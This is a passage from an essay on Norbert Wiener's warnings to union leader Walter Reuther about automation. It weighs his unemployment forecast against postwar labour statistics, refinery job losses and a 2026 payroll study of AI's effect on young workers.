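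Reuther and Wiener agreed about the danger, but Reuther wanted to secure the gains through contracts, while Wiener wanted labor to have a stake in the machines themselves. A union leader had good reasons to prefer contracts. A union that made automatic machinery would have to sell it to the companies with which it was negotiating, and its profits would rise as those companies replaced its own members. It could have used the money to support them, but members who lost their jobs to the union's machines might still have resented it, a difficulty Wiener did not mention.

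The union would also have had to raise the capital and develop a cheap computer that did not yet exist. That was an enormous gamble on a crisis Wiener expected to be ten or twenty years away, when the issue of Ford's pensions was only weeks away. None of the sources gives Reuther's reasons for letting the proposal drop, but these difficulties would have been enough.

His policy had critics on the left. Some Marxists complained that he refused to support workers who resisted automation on the shop floor, told them not to fight progress, and never asked them what the new machines were like to work with. Others thought it utopian to believe that capitalism could solve the problem with sensible regulation.

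In *Progress without People*, Noble makes a more detailed case for resistance. He responds to the economist David Ricardo, who admitted that machinery had caused great suffering in the early nineteenth century but argued that workers who opposed it would lose even more jobs to competitors. Noble thinks this argument made more sense when firms were tied to one country, because a company can now modernize with its workers' cooperation and then move production abroad anyway. He criticizes most union officials for accepting that labor had to help employers compete.

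Noble criticizes a real weakness in Reuther's approach. Yearly raises help people who keep their jobs, and layoff pay helps those who have just lost them, but neither helps a young person the factory never hires. Still, refusing new machinery would not have protected that person either if the work went to another company. Noble relies on fierce opposition to make resistance effective, and he was writing in 1995, after decades of plant closures. In 1949 the car companies were still expanding in the United States, and Reuther had good reason to think he could make them share their profits.

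Noble's history suggests another policy, which Wiener did not offer Reuther. After the war General Electric worked on "record-playback," a system that recorded a machinist's movements on tape and then repeated them. A rival system, numerical control, used instructions that a programmer wrote in an office. Noble argues that managers preferred the second system partly because it gave them more control over skilled workers. If he is right, a union could have accepted automation but fought for machines that its members would program. Neither Wiener, who wrote about who should own the new machines, nor Reuther, who bargained over who should get the money, paid much attention to the different ways the machines could be built.

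### Responsibility for ideas that others will reach

Triclot identifies a deeper difficulty in Wiener's position. Wiener was one scientist among many in the debate over the arms race, but he spoke about automation as the founder of cybernetics and felt personally responsible for what he had helped to invent. Yet he also believed that modern inventions no longer depended on a single inventor. If somebody else would soon have had the same ideas, it is hard to see what he was responsible for.

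Wiener eventually chose publicity over secrecy, which Triclot calls a "fragile solution," and the letter to Reuther shows why. If the method was obvious, General Electric lost little when Wiener refused to help, and the UAW would have gained little from his secrets. If his help was valuable, giving it to anyone, including a union, risked bringing the automatic factory closer.

Even if an inventor cannot prevent an outcome because somebody else will do the work, he can still decide whether to take part in it, just as a man may refuse to join a theft that will go ahead without him. This is enough to justify turning down General Electric. But Wiener wanted to do more than refuse, and he told Reuther that it was "manifestly not enough to take a negative attitude."

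Wiener could still give the union time to prepare. Engineers elsewhere might soon design the same machine, but they had no particular reason to tell the people whose jobs it would take. Wiener could warn them early, and Reuther could act on the warning in ways a mathematician could not. The warning would be useful if the union acted on it before the machines arrived, even if other people could also have invented them.

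## Did the unemployment that Wiener forecast arrive?

In his 1949 letter to Reuther, Wiener guessed that a critical situation was "bound to arise under any condition in some ten to twenty years," or between 1959 and 1969. If a war made it urgent to replace workers who had joined the armed forces, he thought a concentrated effort to build automatic factories "might well lead to large scale industrial unemployment within two years." He expected the severity of the crisis to depend partly on who owned the machines.

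Wiener did not tell Reuther how much unemployment would count as critical, but he was more definite in other writings from these years. In *Cybernetics* he wrote that once the second industrial revolution was complete, "the average human being of mediocre attainments or less has nothing to sell" that anyone would pay for. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in August 1950, he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke," though he admitted in the same book that he was no expert on the economics.

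In 1949, the year of the letter, The New York Times asked Wiener to describe the coming machine age. He wrote two drafts of an article, "The Machine Age," but gave up on it when an editor asked him to resend the first draft, to be combined with the second, while he was traveling in Mexico. A scholar researching Karl Popper found the second draft at MIT in December 2012, and *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) printed long excerpts. Wiener warned that the new machines could reduce a routine factory worker's value until he was "not worth hiring at any price." If companies went on valuing people as they did, the result would be "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty." Yet he conceded that nobody could say, without more experience, when it would pay to use a machine instead of a person, and the date of the crisis depended on this.

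### The national figures

The depression of the 1930s is a benchmark for Wiener's forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1932 to date* puts average unemployment at 24.9 percent in 1933, the worst year, and at 5.9 percent in 1949, when Wiener wrote to Reuther during a mild recession.

The Korean War began ten months after the letter. Unemployment fell from 5.3 percent in 1950 to 3.0 percent in 1952, when the two years in Wiener's forecast ended, and then to 2.9 percent in 1953, the lowest annual rate between 1946 and 1995. Employers mostly met their need for workers by hiring people who had been out of work. The civilian labor force hardly changed between 1950 and 1952, but the number of people with jobs rose by 1.3 million.

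Korea was a poor test of the two-year forecast, though, because the war never made it an "immediate necessity," in Wiener's words, to replace workers with machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he was thinking of a war with a major power such as Russia, which he thought would bring in the automatic age within five years, much as the Battle of Britain had sped up the development of radar. He kept that passage in the 1954 edition, after the Korean War had ended, so he apparently did not think the war he had in mind had happened yet.

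That excuse does not apply to the longer forecast, of ten to twenty years. Unemployment was 5.5 percent in 1959, peaked at 6.7 percent in 1961, and fell to 3.5 percent by 1969. The Vietnam War helped to keep it low in the last few years, but even the peak was far below the level of the 1930s. Wiener kept the same estimate in the 1954 edition, but the forecast is still wrong if counted from that year, because annual unemployment did not exceed 5.9 percent from 1964 to 1974.

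The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, but the low rate in these decades did not hide a crisis. The number of Americans in civilian jobs rose from 57.7 million in 1949 to 77.9 million in 1969, and the share of the population working or looking for work also rose slightly.

### Oil refineries and car plants

Some workers did lose their jobs to the kind of machine Wiener described. He noted in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that automatic control was already common in plants where material flows continuously, such as oil refineries. Oil moves through pipes, so no machine has to pick it up, and instruments can measure its temperature and pressure as it passes.

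Noble describes how computers took over this work. In March 1959 the Texaco refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, received the first digital computer designed to control an industrial plant. At first, refinery computers usually read the instruments, calculated the best settings and printed them out, and an operator adjusted the valves. During the 1960s refineries began connecting the computers to the valves too, which closed the feedback loop. By 1964 the industry had about a hundred digital computers running or on order.

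Noble's figures give this picture of refinery employment, with other staff as the difference between his totals and his production workers:

| Year | Production workers | Other staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 113,800 | 32,000 | 145,800 |
| 1957 | 112,500 | 41,400 | 153,900 |
| 1964 | 81,900 | 32,000 | 113,900 |

Refinery production jobs barely fell before 1957, then dropped by 27 percent in seven years. Refineries also had 9,400 fewer staff outside production in 1964 than in 1957, and no more than in 1947. These totals do not support the *Oil and Gas Journal*, a trade paper, which maintained that computers did not reduce staff overall because a refinery would need at least as many new technical people as it lost operators.

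The timing fits Wiener's forecast, but computers cannot explain the whole loss. Some of the hundred machines had not yet arrived in 1964, and many of the others only produced recommendations. Companies were also cutting crews and attacking union work rules in these years. Humble Oil's refinery at Baytown, Texas, shrank from 6,752 workers in 1948 to 3,816 in 1962, and for most of that time no refinery had a digital computer built for the job.

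The Baytown workers' experience was close to what Wiener feared. Of those who lost their jobs, 38 percent became long-term unemployed. Black workers, women, people under 22 and people over 45 suffered most. Refinery companies also stopped replacing people who left, which Noble calls "silent firing." The workers who stayed had less power to object, because a few supervisors could now run a refinery through a strike. In August 1962, supervisors kept Shell's Houston refinery running at nearly full capacity during a strike, and the union had to accept the loss of 433 jobs.

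None of this was large enough to show up in the national figures. The refineries lost 31,900 production jobs between 1947 and 1964, while civilian employment in the United States grew by 12.3 million.

Car plants, which Wiener had used as his example, are weaker evidence for his forecast. When the Ford executive Del Harder coined the word "automation" in 1947, he meant hydraulic, pneumatic and electrical equipment. By October 1948 his department had approved some 500 devices at a total cost of $3 million, and expected them to raise production by 20 percent and eliminate 1,000 jobs. That came to $3,000 for each job it expected to eliminate, or about a year's pay for a car worker, so Ford had a good reason to buy the devices that had nothing to do with cybernetics. The equipment used almost no feedback and hardly any computers, yet it was at the center of the public argument about automation,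 a word General Motors forbade its executives to use.

### Why was the forecast wrong?

*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, blames the failure of Wiener's forecast on bad economics. The post accepts that automation put more than a million American factory workers out of work, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, in a first wave that began in the 1960s. But it argues that Wiener overlooked the ways an economy creates other work.

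The post illustrates this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labor to make and a bun takes one. Thirty units of labor then produce ten hot dogs and ten buns. If a machine halves the labor needed for a hot dog, the same output takes ten fewer units. Some workers move from hot dogs to buns, and everyone still has work. The thirty units now produce fifteen of each.

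The refineries partly fit this pattern. Noble cites a study in which productivity rose by roughly 250 percent between 1947 and 1966 while production jobs fell by 31 percent. If that means each worker produced three and a half times as much, refineries with constant sales would have needed 71 percent fewer workers. Growing demand for oil products therefore saved more than half of the threatened jobs. The remaining workers had to look for other work, and many at Baytown could not find any.

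Wiener had a reason to doubt that demand would keep up. In a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that an automatic factory could easily produce more than the whole market could consume. The hot dog example assumes that people will eat 50 percent more of them. Wiener was right that the market for one product can run out, but people who have enough hot dogs can spend their money on something else, and somebody has to provide it. He had even listed some places where displaced workers might go. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he exempted the corner grocery and the corner garage from automation because they were too small to afford the machines or their work was too varied, and he thought farm laborers were partly safe too. He did not ask how many people such trades could employ.

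Some commenters on the LessWrong post defended Wiener. One argued that the second industrial revolution had not happened yet, since machines had mostly devalued human limbs rather than human brains. If a machine could do any job that a person of average intelligence can do, and cost less to run than the minimum wage, new industries would not help displaced workers, because employers would use the machine there too. In the hot dog example, people who lost their jobs making hot dogs could not move to making buns if a machine already made buns more cheaply.

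This is a good answer to the economic objection, but it supports only part of the forecast. Wiener gave Reuther a date and a similar one in his book, although the same commenter could not find a time scale in his writings and doubted that he had one. By 1969, machines were nowhere near replacing ordinary judgment. In the 1964 interview, a few weeks before he died, Wiener himself said that computers did not compare with people in handling "data that haven't yet jelled," and that it was not economical to make them try. He still expected machines to take many more jobs.

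If Wiener's defenders treat every year of low unemployment as proof that the machines are not good enough yet, no evidence could count against his forecast. To avoid this, they need a way to judge the machines separately from their effect on jobs.

### AI and jobs since 2022

AI systems are now a better test, because they can do much of the work that once needed human judgment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time. The systems have improved considerably since then, and by the time of the study about half of American workers were using AI.

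Mass unemployment has not followed. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports a 4% rate for November 2026, which is lower than in any year from 1959 to 1965. This time, however, the rate fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The monthly figures cannot show how many people left because of AI and how many retired or left for other reasons.

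Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford looked for the effects of AI in records from ADP, a payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

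Overall, they found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment rose by about 6 percent in the sample, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group. They cite three studies from 2025, one by Chandar himself, that also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

The results for workers aged 22 to 25 are very different. For every 100 of them in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026, while in the three less exposed groups 100 had become 110. Employment in the exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The firms had hired fewer young workers, much as the oil companies had done with their silent firing, but had not dismissed them faster than before. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to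 do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Employment in the more and less exposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is wider in ADP's records than in national surveys, and the sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations. Education is the most serious complication. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. The difference shrank to 9 points after the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, which could be due to chance, after they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. Perhaps the market for young graduates was weakening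 anyway. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses, so adjusting for education may also remove part of its real effect.

The overall result counts against a general collapse in employment so far, but young workers are less than a tenth of the sample, so they could do badly without changing it much. Their losses are the best evidence for the mechanism Wiener described, in which a machine takes over routine judgment and an employer no longer needs the person who supplied it. He expected this to happen to clerks as well as factory workers. He did not foresee that experience would protect people, or that spending on AI would help create factory jobs, as it did in November 2026.

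Wiener also expected competition from machines to push wages down. In the payroll records, employers have reduced hiring but changed base pay little. The young people they did not hire could still look for work in less exposed occupations, where employment for their age group grew by 10 percent. That growth offset most of the losses, leaving the group's total employment about 2 percent lower than in November 2022. His forecast of unemployment would come true only if machines took over those other jobs too, or if employers in those occupations stopped hiring.
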